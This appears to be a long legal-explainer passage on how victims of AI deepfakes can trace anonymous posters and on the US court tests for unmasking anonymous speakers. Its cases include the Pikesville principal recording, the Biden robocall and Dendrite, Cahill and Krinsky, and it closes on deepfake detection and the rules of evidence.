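One row is rarely enough to identify the poster, but two or three from unrelated companies that point to the same person make a decent case. Before naming anyone, the principal would be wise to ask the subscriber who else uses the connection, since a mistaken accusation could harm a stranger much as the video harmed her. She then amends her complaint to replace "John Doe" with the person's name, and serves it. After that, she can use ordinary discovery to demand messages, devices and AI accounts directly from the defendant.

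### The Pikesville recording

Police in Maryland traced a fake recording of a school principal that spread online in January 2024. In it, Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish parents. Eiswert told detectives the same day that he had never said it. He also named a suspect, the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, with whom he had discussed not renewing Darien's contract.

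Price (2024) reported in the Baltimore Sun that the recording first went out by email, at about 10 p.m. on January 16, to Darien and two physical education teachers. One of the teachers sent it to several news outlets and to a student, who spread it on social media. It went viral within about half an hour. The email gave police a Google account to trace, which the later reposts could not have done.

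Over two months, detectives subpoenaed Google, AT&T and T-Mobile. The records led to an IP address in the name of Darien's grandmother, who lived in Los Angeles, according to Law & Crime. The IP address alone would have pointed to her, but the recovery phone number on the Google account was Darien's. School network logs also showed that he had used OpenAI's tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat on three days, most recently the day before the clip came out. The logs are much weaker evidence, since many people in schools use chatbots.

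According to Baltimore County Police's *Athletic Director Charged in Pikesville High School AI Case* (2024), one of the two forensic analysts who examined the audio found traces of AI-generated content, and the other concluded that the recording was not authentic. Their work supported Eiswert's denial but couldn't identify who had made the clip. Police arrested Darien on April 25, a little over three months after opening the case.

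The best evidence came later because police, who had a warrant for Darien's phone, needed nine months to unlock it. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reported that prosecutors then told the court Darien had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", opened an account on a cloning website, bought a subscription and uploaded audio of a private 2023 conversation with Eiswert. They said he had also put a file called "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3" in his Gmail account. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant does not admit guilt but accepts that prosecutors could prove the case, and received four months in jail.

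A private plaintiff could have obtained the subscriber records and the recovery number, but she could not have obtained a search warrant or got the files in the Gmail account from Google. She might also have had no suspect. Eiswert sued the school system and Darien only after police had done the tracing, and The Baltimore Banner reported that the parties settled on undisclosed terms.

### The Biden robocall

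Phone calls are easier to trace than videos because each phone company that carries a call knows which company passed it on. The calls that imitated Biden, which reached thousands of New Hampshire voters on January 21, 2024, had a false caller ID that pointed to a former state Democratic Party chair. Investigators can still trace such calls through the Industry Traceback Group, an American telecom industry body that follows the chain of companies backward.

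Sixteen days after the calls, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office identified a Texas company called Life Corporation and a man named Walter Monk as the source (*Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update*, 2024). The office also sent subpoenas and notices telling companies to preserve their documents.

The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined Steve Kramer, describes how investigators then found the person who had ordered the calls. Lingo Telecom, the first provider in the chain, identified Life as its customer. Life said that a related company, Voice Broadcasting, had used its equipment, and that Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer. Investigators then obtained emails in which Kramer supplied the script, the recording, a list of voters and the phone number to display.

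Kramer didn't make the recording. A payment record showed that his father sent $150 to the man who did, whom TechSpot named as Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician. Carpenter said that the job took about 20 minutes and cost him a dollar, and that he thought Biden's campaign had approved it. If that is true, he didn't know the recording was unauthorized, and a plaintiff who traced only him would have sued the wrong person.

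According to Biometric Update's *Maker confesses to Biden audio deepfakes flagged by Pindrop*, detection software from the security firm Pindrop identified ElevenLabs as the maker of the voice generator used for the audio. Such a result can't identify the user, but it gives investigators another company to ask for records.

Kramer was identified, but Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he refused to pay either the FCC's fine or a court judgment against him. A federal judge had entered the $22,500 default judgment for three voters in November 2025 after he failed to appear.

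### Records held by AI services

A company that runs a generator on its own servers may keep a customer's account details, payment records, prompts, uploaded files and outputs. These could identify someone who hid their identity when posting a video but not when making it.

The principal could ask the AI company whether its records show an account under the email address that the platform gave her, or which account produced the video file. The second question is easier to answer if the generator embeds an identifying mark. If the log shows that the account holder typed the words she appears to say in the video, that person can hardly claim to have believed it was real.

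It is less clear whether she could get the prompts. The Stored Communications Act predates AI services by decades, and an AI company could argue that a prompt is the contents of a communication, which the Act forbids it to disclose to her. Federal law also doesn't generally require the company to keep prompts.

Most public evidence about AI companies' records comes from cases involving children. American law requires online services to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports to police. xAI, which was renamed SpaceXAI in July 2026, said that month in its lawsuit against a Grok user, Terry Harwood, that it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests (quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem,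 Sues a User*, 2026). That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, but it isn't a success rate, since several reports can concern one user and investigations take months.

The number of reports is also hard to reconcile with what xAI had told the Senate. In a letter dated April 22, Fernández (2026), the company's head of government affairs for the Americas, put the total for 2026 so far at over 127,000. The two figures may count different things. The larger one might include older reports that xAI resubmitted in January, but the company did not explain the gap in either document.

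xAI filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and NCMEC initially judged over 90% of them unusable by police because they contained too little about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). xAI later resubmitted them with more detail. The original reports broke no rule about content, because the law does not specify what a report must include, according to an NCMEC statement quoted by Senator Chuck Grassley, who led the inquiry. Fernández wrote that every report in 2026 had the fuller data, and that xAI keeps this data for 12 months.

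Plaintiffs suing xAI dispute that account. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) described Jane Doe 4, a Wyoming woman whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of her at about age 11. The plaintiffs say xAI sent only one tip about her, in February 2026, without the generated images or the stepfather's IP address, and did not supply the address when officials repeatedly asked for it. Her lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) say xAI never replied, which delayed the investigation for weeks.

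If the allegation is true, Fernández's assurance about every 2026 report was wrong. xAI did not respond to a request for comment on the case, and no court has ruled on it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of an August update from NCMEC supports a weaker version of his claim. xAI's reports now include subscriber details and, where relevant, the prompts, but only "the majority" include location information. After Oregon and Virginia sued in November, the company said it screens every prompt, checks every output, and notifies law enforcement when people try to break its safeguards (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*), but a company can screen prompts without storing them.

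The principal would get no help from this system, because the reporting duty covers only child exploitation. She would depend on her own subpoena and whatever records the company had chosen to keep.

### Where the trail ends

People can open AI accounts under false names, just as they can on social media. xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities, according to Al Jazeera's *xAI sues user for exploiting AI tool to sexualise minors*. Payment and login records are harder to fake, but a free account has no payment record.

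Login records can also fail to identify the poster. The address may belong to a café or a university, where hundreds of people share a connection. It may belong to a virtual private network (VPN), a service that relays its customers' traffic so that websites record the service's address instead of theirs. The principal can subpoena the VPN company if it is within the court's jurisdiction, but some VPN companies keep no record of which customer was using an address.

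Even when a foreign company has the records, a plaintiff may not be able to get them. FlavaWorks left one site administrator off its list of subpoenas because he used Proton Mail, a Swiss service that an American subpoena can't compel. A plaintiff can ask a foreign court for help, but this is slow and expensive, and the court will apply its own law.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, and run it on their own computer, where its developer generally can't see their prompts. The evidence is then on that computer, which the principal can examine only after she has found its owner. But the operator of an app built on an open model may have account and payment records, even though the model's developer has none. Three of the plaintiffs in the xAI suit say the images of them came from such an app.

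Reposts can make the first upload hard to find. Records about the three accounts that reposted the video of the principal lead only to the reposters. The account she thinks is the original may have copied the video from a private group chat, and if the first poster has deleted it, the platform may no longer have anything to search. She can subpoena the reposters as witnesses and ask where they got it. They may also tell her without a subpoena, which is cheaper and faster.

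## The tests US courts apply before revealing an anonymous speaker

The principal can trace the video only if judges enforce her subpoenas, and the platform or the account holder may object to them. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on what a plaintiff must show before a court unmasks an anonymous speaker, so state courts and lower federal courts have written their own tests. Courts began writing these tests in the late 1990s, when companies started suing people who criticized them on stock message boards.

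In *John Doe No. 1 v. Patrick Cahill and Julia Cahill* (2005), known as *Doe v. Cahill*, Chief Justice Steele of the Delaware Supreme Court ranked the tests by strictness. The weakest requires only that the plaintiff have a good-faith basis for suing. The next requires a complaint that would survive a motion to dismiss, meaning that its allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim. A stricter test requires enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, which a defendant wins if the plaintiff's evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Some courts add further steps.

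### Good faith

The good-faith test comes from a Virginia trial court's 2000 decision, *In re Subpoena Duces Tecum to America Online*. A publicly traded company was suing several anonymous people in Indiana over posts in a stock-trading chat room hosted by America Online (AOL), which refused to name them. The judge decided that AOL had to comply if the company had a legitimate, good-faith basis for contending that it might be the victim of unlawful conduct and needed the names to advance its claim. The judge found that the company met this test and ruled against AOL. The Virginia Supreme Court reversed the order in 2001 on a separate ground, that the company had not justified suing anonymously itself.

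Good faith is hard for a judge to check. California judges later complained that the test offered "no practical, reliable way" to do so, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008). The test can also be easy to meet. In *Cahill*, a case about blog comments on a city councilman, one comment misspelled his name as "Gahill". The trial judge thought this might reasonably imply that the councilman, who was married, had had a same-sex affair. Steele thought a typing error was just as likely.

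A Virginia statute sets a similar test with more conditions. The plaintiff must show that the communication is or may be unlawful, or that she has a good-faith basis for saying so. She must also show that other reasonable efforts to identify the speaker have failed, that the identity matters to her case, that no motion challenging the suit's viability is pending, and that the company she is subpoenaing probably has the information. The company must notify the speaker, who can object.

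A carpet cleaner, Hadeed, used the statute to seek the identities of seven Yelp reviewers because it couldn't match their reviews to its customer records. Yelp urged the Virginia Court of Appeals to require Hadeed to show that its claim had merit on both the law and the facts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Virginia Court Confirms Standard for Revealing Identities of Anonymous Online Defamers*. The court applied the statute instead and ruled for Hadeed in 2014. A year later the Virginia Supreme Court vacated that ruling, but only because Virginia courts had no power to subpoena documents from a company in California.

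### Surviving a motion to dismiss

*Columbia Insurance v. Seescandy.com* (1999) is the usual authority for the next test. Someone had registered a web address using the name of See's Candy, and the company that owned the trademarks did not know whom to sue. A federal judge in California set four conditions. The plaintiff had to

- identify the defendant specifically enough to show that a real person or entity existed whom the court could hear a case against
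- list the steps it had already taken to find the defendant
- show that its suit could withstand a motion to dismiss
- file a request explaining which records it wanted, from whom, and why they would probably identify the defendant

The judge found the trademark claim strong enough and let the company propose specific discovery. The judge also read the third condition strictly, comparing it to the probable cause police need for a warrant and requiring some showing that a wrongful act had actually happened.

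How well a motion-to-dismiss test protects an anonymous speaker depends on what a state requires in a complaint. In Delaware at the time of *Cahill*, a plaintiff only had to give general notice of her claim. Steele pointed out that his court had recently let a libel suit proceed while conceding that the defendant might later succeed in portraying it as silly. That did no constitutional harm when the plaintiff already knew whom she was suing, but in a John Doe suit the speaker would lose their anonymity before anyone examined the evidence.

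Illinois requires more because its complaints must allege specific facts. Its Rule 224 lets someone file a sworn petition before suing, solely to learn who may be responsible for an injury. In *Hadley v. Doe* (2015), a commenter calling himself Fuboy had written under a newspaper article that Bill Hadley, a candidate for a county board, was "a Sandusky waiting to be exposed", referring to Jerry Sandusky, a football coach then facing charges of sexually abusing children. The comment also mentioned the view from Hadley's front door, which faced an elementary school. The Illinois Supreme Court held that Hadley's petition had to meet the state's motion-to-dismiss standard, found that it did, and let him learn the commenter's name.

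### *Dendrite* and proof of each element

An appeals panel of the New Jersey Superior Court set out the best-known test in *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001). Dendrite provided products and services to drug companies. Between March and June 2000, a person using the name "xxplrr" posted nine comments on Yahoo's message board about the company. Some said that Dendrite was changing how it recognized revenue to boost its earnings, and one said that its president was trying to sell the company and that two possible buyers had turned him down. A Dendrite vice president swore that these claims were false.

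Under the panel's test, a court should take these steps before ordering disclosure:

1. Require the plaintiff to try to notify the poster, including by a message on the same board, and give the poster time to respond.
2. Require the plaintiff to set out the exact statements it is suing over.
3. Decide whether the plaintiff has made a prima facie showing, meaning evidence that would support each element of the claim if nothing contradicted it.
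4. Balance the poster's right to speak anonymously against the strength of that showing and the plaintiff's need for the name.

Dendrite failed at the third step because it had not shown that the posts caused harm. It blamed them for fluctuations in its share price. Over the period it chose, the shares rose on 32 days and fell on 40, for a total loss of less than a dollar a share. In the days immediately after xxplrr's posts, the price rose. The company also said that the posts might hurt its ability to hire, but gave no evidence. The panel agreed that Dendrite's complaint would have survived an ordinary motion to dismiss, so the choice of test decided whether xxplrr stayed anonymous.

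Dendrite did get an order identifying two other posters. In a companion decision, *Immunomedics, Inc. v. Jean Doe*, the same New Jersey Superior Court panel upheld a subpoena for the identity of a poster called Moonshine. Immunomedics accused her of being an employee who had broken a confidentiality agreement.

A New Jersey appeals court has since limited the *Dendrite* test. In *Warren Hospital v. John Does (1-10)*, the defendants had allegedly broken into a hospital's computer system and used it to send defamatory messages to employees. The court saw little reason to give people who reached their audience that way the test's full protection (Bick, 2013, *Identifying Unnamed Online Speakers*).

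### *Cahill* and actual malice

In September 2004 someone calling himself "Proud Citizen" posted two comments on a blog that a Delaware newspaper sponsored for residents of Smyrna. One compared Patrick Cahill, a city councilman, unfavorably with the mayor and referred to his "obvious mental deterioration". The other called him paranoid. Cahill and his wife Julia sued four anonymous commenters, obtained their IP addresses from the blog's owner, and traced Proud Citizen's to Comcast. After Comcast warned him, Proud Citizen asked the court to protect his identity.

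The Delaware Supreme Court adopted two of the four *Dendrite* steps. The plaintiff must make reasonable efforts to notify the speaker and produce enough evidence to defeat a motion for summary judgment. The court considered the requirement to quote the exact statements redundant, because a plaintiff with enough evidence would already have quoted them. It also dropped the balancing step.

The summary-judgment standard has an exception for plaintiffs who are public figures. Cahill held elected office, so at trial he would have to prove actual malice. Steele listed six elements of such a claim and thought a plaintiff could easily support five of them with a copy of the post, affidavits from readers who took it as defamatory, and a sworn statement that it is false. But he called the sixth, actual malice, "difficult, if not impossible" to prove without the speaker's identity, and didn't require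 evidence of it at this stage. Without this exception, few public figures could unmask an anonymous speaker, even when the statement was clearly false.

The drawback of the exception is that a critic who makes an honest mistake about a politician may lose their anonymity in a case the politician later loses. The exception also means that, in a court that follows *Cahill*, the principal wouldn't have to settle whether she is a public official before learning the account holder's name.

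Cahill still lost because the court decided that no reasonable reader would take the comments as statements of fact. It ordered the trial court to dismiss his claim against Proud Citizen. The court also observed that someone wronged by a blog post can reply on the same blog to the same readers, as Cahill apparently had. The wider suit ended in a settlement, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Cahill v. Doe (Schaeffer)* (2007).

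### *Krinsky* and the California rule

California's leading opinion is *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (Elia, 2008). Lisa Krinsky, former president of a drug development company, filed suit in Florida against ten anonymous posters and subpoenaed Yahoo in California. Yahoo told the posters that it would comply in 15 days unless someone objected. One poster who objected, "Senor_Pinche_Wey", had called three executives "boobs, losers and crooks" and posted a list of crude mock resolutions, one of which referred to Krinsky's "fake medical degree".

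The court in Krinsky required a prima facie showing but did not tie the test to summary judgment, because procedural rules differ between states. The evidence can be slight if it supports a reasonable inference, and the plaintiff has to produce only the facts she can access. Krinsky lost because the judges read the posts as abuse rather than factual claims. That reading was generous to the poster, since it is easy to check whether someone has a medical degree, but the joke about her degree appeared among insults that nobody would take literally.

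The same test led to a different result in the California Court of Appeal's *ZL Technologies v. Doe* (2017). ZL, a software company, had sued seven people who posted harsh reviews of it as an employer on Glassdoor. The trial judge compared the reviews to writing on bathroom walls and refused to enforce ZL's subpoena for the reviewers' identities. More than a year later, the court dismissed the suit because ZL had not served the defendants, whom it could not identify. The appeals court reversed both decisions, finding that every review contained or implied some checkable claim, such as that nearly half the staff left each year. The ruling came almost five years after ZL filed its suit in August 2012.

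The judges also held that courts must ensure that someone makes reasonable efforts to notify the speaker. This will often be the website, which knows how to reach them. *Krinsky* had rejected Delaware's rule that the plaintiff post the notice on the original message board, since the board may have closed and few plaintiffs want to revive interest in a false claim about them. ZL did not have to try every other way of finding the reviewers first. If a statement is defamatory on its face, the court presumes injury, so the plaintiff doesn't need to show harm, which Dendrite had failed to do. An earlier California Court of Appeal ruling applied *Krinsky* to private emails that an anonymous person had sent to a film producer and an industry executive, so the test isn't confined to public posts.

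### *Mobilisa* and the dispute over balancing

*Mobilisa v. Doe* (2007) arose from an intimate message that Nelson Ludlow, the founder and chief executive of Mobilisa, sent from his work account to a woman he was having an affair with. Six days later, according to the law firm Osborn Maledon's *Mobilisa, Inc. v. Doe 1* (2007), an anonymous sender emailed the message's contents to Mobilisa's management team and others. The company claimed that someone had broken into its computer system, and it subpoenaed the Arizona service that the sender had used.

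In *Mobilisa v. Doe*, the trial judge applied *Cahill* and ordered disclosure. The Arizona Court of Appeals agreed that the company had enough evidence, but sent the case back because the judge had not balanced the parties' interests. It made that balancing a third step, after notice and evidence. The reasons Judge Timmer gave in the opinion included letting courts consider how badly the plaintiff needs the speaker's name and whether the plaintiff could get it some other way.

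Delaware and California reject a separate balancing step. Steele wrote that "the summary judgment test is itself the balance", and that another step would only complicate the analysis. The more basic argument in *Krinsky* is that the First Amendment doesn't protect a statement if there is a factual and legal basis for believing it is libel, so the speaker has no First Amendment right for the court to weigh. The District of Columbia's highest court also rejected separate balancing, in a case about a tipster who had reported a company, Solers, to a trade association, which investigated and cleared it. The court instead asks whether the speaker's identity is important to the litigation, which it will be if the plaintiff can't serve the speaker without it.

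The *Krinsky* argument is incomplete because a prima facie showing is only one side's evidence, and a statement that looks false at this stage may turn out to be true. Disclosure can also harm some speakers much more than others. The evidence could be equally strong against an employee who would lose her job and a competitor who would be mildly embarrassed. In *ZL Technologies*, Twitter and the advocacy group Public Citizen compared disclosure to a preliminary injunction, which judges decide by weighing the harm to each side as well as the likely result. ZL replied that balancing could prevent someone with a good case from ever pursuing it. When Maryland's highest court endorsed the *Dendrite* test in 2009, some of its judges objected to the balancing step for a similar reason, fearing that trial judges would use it to override ordinary defamation law.

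The dispute over balancing probably affects fewer cases than the amount of argument suggests. The claims in *Dendrite*, *Cahill* and *Krinsky* all failed on the law or the evidence before any judge had to balance the two sides' interests. *Mobilisa* is unusual because the plaintiff passed the evidence test and still didn't get the name, at least at first. Even where judges do balance, the result tends to follow the evidence. In *Highfields Capital v. Doe* (2005), a hedge fund wanted to identify someone who had posted sarcastic messages under a version of its name. The federal magistrate found too little evidence of a legal wrong and added that the fund would also have lost on balancing, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Legal Protections for Anonymous Speech in California*. Many federal judges in northern California now use the *Highfields* test, which requires competent evidence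 for every essential fact and then a comparison of the harms to each side.

### Other kinds of speech and speaker

Most of these tests assume that a plaintiff is suing an anonymous speaker for defamation. Courts adjust them when the speech is commercial, the anonymous person is only a witness, or the claim is copyright infringement.

In *In re Anonymous Online Speakers*, Quixtar, the company that ran Amway's business in North America, accused a rival group of organizing an anonymous smear campaign through blogs and videos. A trial judge applied *Cahill* and ordered a witness to identify three of five speakers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the order stand. It suggested that courts should choose the test based on the nature of the speech, and that *Cahill*, which involved political criticism, was poorly suited to a commercial dispute.

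Courts apply a different but also strict test when the anonymous speaker is a potential witness rather than a defendant. In *Doe v. 2TheMart.com* (2001), shareholders had sued a company for fraud, and the company subpoenaed the names of 23 people who had posted on message boards about it, none of whom were defendants. The federal judge asked whether the company had sought the names in good faith and for a proper purpose, whether they related to a core claim or defense, whether they were directly and materially relevant, and whether the company could get the information elsewhere. He quashed the subpoena. This test would matter to the principal if she wanted to question an anonymous commenter who claimed to know who had made the video.

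Copyright owners have generally had an easier time identifying anonymous users. In *Sony Music v. Does 1-40* (2004), record companies wanted the names of people sharing music files. A New York federal judge considered how concrete the claim was, how specific the request was, whether the companies had other ways to get the names, how much they needed them, and how much privacy the users could expect. He reasoned that file sharing expresses very little and ruled for the companies. The federal appeals court in New York adopted these factors in *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010) and accepted a detailed complaint with a list of the songs as sufficient.

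But copyright claims can also target criticism. *Court will not allow TikTok creator to identify anonymous Redditor*, from internetcases, describes a June 2026 ruling by a federal court in California. A creator with about a million followers wanted Reddit to name a user who had posted a 27-second clip of his livestream with a critical paragraph. The judge held that the post was fair use, so there was no infringement and no basis for the subpoena. The ruling did not address the First Amendment question. The creator had also called the post false and defamatory, which suggests that copyright wasn't his main complaint.

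Courts may also have to decide whether to identify a speaker who has already lost the case. In *Signature Management Team v. Doe*, a blogger had linked to a copy of a book belonging to the same group that Quixtar had accused of the smear campaign. The trial court found that he had infringed the group's copyright but declined to identify him. In 2017 a federal appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider, ruling that after a judgment courts should presume in favor of disclosure and the speaker has to argue against it. Mackey (2017), in *Court Recognizes First Amendment Right to Anonymity Even After Speakers Lose Lawsuits*, nonetheless counted the decision as a partial victory for speakers because it confirmed that their protection doesn't end when they lose.

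| Test | What the party seeking the name must show | Notice to the speaker | Separate balancing | Where courts use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith (*AOL*) | A legitimate basis for the claim and a central need for the name | Virginia's statute requires it | No | Virginia, in statutory form |
| Motion to dismiss (*Seescandy*, *Hadley*) | A valid claim on paper; in *Seescandy*, also some sign that a wrong occurred | No fixed rule | No | Some federal courts; Illinois under Rule 224 |
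| *Krinsky* | Evidence for each element, limited to facts the plaintiff can reach | Yes, under later rulings | No | California state courts |
| *Cahill* | Enough evidence to defeat summary judgment, except on actual malice | Yes | No | Delaware; similar in the District of Columbia |
| *Dendrite* | Exact statements and evidence for each element | Yes | Yes | New Jersey, Maryland, New Hampshire, part of New York |
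| *Mobilisa* | Much the same evidence as *Cahill* | Yes | Yes | Arizona |
| *Highfields* | Competent evidence for each essential fact | Usually through the platform | Yes | Many federal cases in northern California |
| *Sony Music* and *Arista* | A concrete claim, a specific request, need, and no other source | Usually through the internet provider | Weighs privacy among the other factors | Federal copyright cases in New York |
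| *2TheMart* | Good faith, core relevance, and no other source | Usually through the platform | No | Federal cases seeking anonymous witnesses |

### Decisions from 2024 to 2026

New York, which had no settled test, moved toward *Dendrite* in May 2024. A blogger called BehindMLM had accused several companies, including GSB, of fraud or of running a Ponzi scheme. GSB won orders against Google in a German court after Google failed to appear, then asked a New York judge to order Google and the domain company GoDaddy to identify the blogger. Neither company opposed the request, and the judge granted it.

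BehindMLM's operator learned of the subpoenas and appealed. In *Matter of GSB Gold Std. Corp. AG v Google LLC* (2024), five judges of the New York Appellate Division unanimously quashed the subpoenas. GSB hadn't tried to notify her, although her website had a contact form. The German orders proved nothing about the articles, because the orders were uncontested and she had never been a party. GSB's sworn petition asserted only in broad terms that the statements were false. Under the ruling, courts should consider the speaker's First Amendment rights, the evidence of defamation, and the balance between the parties. The ruling comes from the appeals court for Manhattan and the Bronx, so New York's highest court could still adopt a different test.

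Anonymous speakers outside the United States have lost some protection. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1782, lets people gather evidence in the United States for use in foreign courts. Gregory Gliner, who lives in London, used it to seek the names behind a website that had accused him of embezzlement, so that he could sue for defamation in Britain. A California judge refused, citing the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Ex Parte Application of Gliner* (Bea, 2025) that this was a mistake, because foreign citizens abroad have no rights under the US Constitution and nothing suggested that the website's operator or author was American or in the country. The court told the judge to reconsider, and to make sure that the domain company notified the operator and author if the subpoenas went ahead.

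A lower court had reasoned differently in a 2019 case in which Watch Tower, the publishing body of the Jehovah's Witnesses, tried to unmask a Reddit critic who lived abroad. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented the critic, the magistrate judge held that the First Amendment could still apply because he used an American platform and had American readers. The *Gliner* court accepted that American readers have rights of their own, but found no evidence that the website in its case had any American readers.

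Courts can find that a speaker is foreign on fairly weak evidence. In December 2024 a California judge let a Korean woman subpoena Google over anonymous YouTube videos, and inferred that the people who posted them were Korean citizens partly because they spoke colloquial Korean, according to an excerpt published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2024). An American citizen could also speak colloquial Korean. It is awkward for anonymous speakers to prove their citizenship without revealing their names, though a lawyer could probably do it for them. The ACLU of Northern California (2025) argued in *Kim v. Google*, an appeal about another Korean request, that the foreign-evidence statute should not let people avoid the *Highfields* test.

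### How high the bar should be

One argument for a demanding test is that some people sue only to learn a speaker's name. Steele, relying on a law review article from 2000, thought that "many" defamation plaintiffs did this, and that a critic's name was itself a valuable form of relief because a plaintiff who learned it could drop the case and take revenge. Public Citizen, whose lawyer Paul Levy argued against disclosure in *Dendrite*, *Cahill* and *GSB*, said in a brief in *Mobilisa* that companies had used such suits to find and fire employees. Law students at a Stanford clinic wrote a brief in *GSB* for Reddit, Yelp and other platforms about how much a single disclosure can reveal. A later ruling for the speaker can't undo that exposure, and Stanford Law School's *NY Appellate Court Protects Anonymous Speech Following Juelsgaard Clinic Brief* (2024) summarizes the brief as saying that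 identifying the author of one post can expose everything that person has ever written under the same account.

A plaintiff who fails to unmask anyone can also suffer permanent harm. ZL lost its entire case for a time because the court wouldn't let it find out whom to serve. In Texas, the company Andra spent years trying to identify Glassdoor reviewers through the state's pre-suit procedure without ever suing them. By the time the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2019, Andra had missed its deadline to sue, so the court dismissed the dispute as moot. EFF saw the ruling as good for anonymous speakers because it discourages others from spending years on pre-suit petitions. But it also means that a speaker with a determined lawyer may defeat a genuine claim by delay. Stricter tests also cost plaintiffs more, because they must pay for affidavits and legal arguments before they know whether the defendant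 has any money.

Nobody seems to have counted how often American courts order unmasking. Bick wrote in 2013 that before *Dendrite*, plaintiffs filed thousands of suits a year to identify internet users and courts enforced the subpoenas almost automatically, but that both had since declined. He credited the decision, but where people post and what companies sue over also changed a lot in that period. Published opinions can't settle the question, because most come from disputes in which the speaker or the platform hired a lawyer. If BehindMLM had not learned of the subpoenas in time, her case would have looked like an uncontested request that a court granted.

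Judges can also limit what happens to a name after they order its disclosure. Bea listed several options, including giving the name only to the plaintiff's lawyers, requiring them to ask the foreign court to seal it, and forbidding its use in any other case. These limits would do little to hinder a plaintiff who intends to sue, but would frustrate one who wants to pass the name to an employer. They mostly just delay exposure, since a plaintiff will usually have to name the defendant publicly once the case proceeds.

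## Whether those tests suit AI-generated impersonation

The leading opinions on unmasking in defamation cases concern written message-board posts, blog comments, emails and employer reviews, and none involved synthetic media. Trial judges often grant unopposed subpoenas in brief, little-read orders, so some have probably already unmasked deepfake posters without explaining which test they applied. A deepfake makes some parts of a claim easier to support than a written accusation does, and other parts harder to judge.

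### Falsity and the victim's word

If an anonymous post accused the principal of stealing school funds, she would have to prove that she hadn't, probably with accounts and an auditor. To rebut the video, she only has to show that she never said the words, and she is the best witness to that.

She can also rely on *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), in which a psychoanalyst sued over quotations in a magazine profile that he said he had never spoken. The Supreme Court held that made-up quotations can defame someone, because readers take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own. A realistic video implies this even more strongly. Its maker can't defend it as opinion, since whether she insulted the families is a question of fact even if the insults are opinions. But the Court also held that changing someone's words is a knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters their meaning.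 A clip that uses a cloned voice to re-enact a speech she really gave might therefore not be false in the legal sense.

In *Cahill*, Steele thought that a plaintiff could support falsity with a sworn statement. This helps a deepfake victim, who can sign an affidavit on the day the video appears. Forensic analysis costs money and takes time, and the platform may delete its login records in the meantime. A person caught on a genuine recording, though, can sign the same affidavit. Lying in it is perjury, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the recording is real, and the best witness may be the anonymous poster.

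A judge could reasonably ask for the sworn denial plus one fact that doesn't depend on the plaintiff's word. The principal might find the public footage that the maker took her face from, or a colleague who can say that the room on screen doesn't exist. If the clip shows a date, her calendar may show that she was somewhere else. A short audio clip with no background noise may contain nothing to check, and then an expert is probably worth the cost.

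### What people and software can detect

A judge who doubts the affidavit may not be able to tell whether the clip is authentic by watching it. Three scholars at Florida State University asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. Legal training made no difference, and participants were most confident about the kind of material they judged worst.

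Scores like these depend on which items the researchers pick, and cruder fakes would have raised them. For unmasking, the direction of the errors matters more than the scores. People too often accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video as fake. A judge who made the same errors would doubt someone whose voice was cloned and believe a politician who claims a real video is fake.

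Detection software also struggles with real-world material. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a 2025 benchmark by Chandra and colleagues, collected fakes that had circulated online during 2024. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on it than on older benchmarks, by a standard performance measure. Commercial detectors did better, but worse than human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have changed since then, so the figures don't describe any current product, but they show how far a tool's advertised accuracy can fall outside the laboratory.

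The reliability of a detector's result also depends on how often people disown genuine recordings, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 90% of real clips and 90% of fake ones. If half of all disowned clips are fake, a "fake" result is right 90% of the time. If only one in ten is fake, it is right half the time.

Some people in the industry are pessimistic about detection. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel held by the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in Boston on October 15, 2026. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe that a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both have worked on provenance data, the main alternative to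 detection, so they know the subject well but aren't neutral about it.

### The draft evidence rules

Judges in unmasking cases usually decide on written papers, but the rules for trial exhibits deal with the same problem. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is what the party says it is. Many states have similar rules. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes how the Iowa Supreme Court applied its version in *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded it. The defense cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video, and the court upheld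 the conviction.

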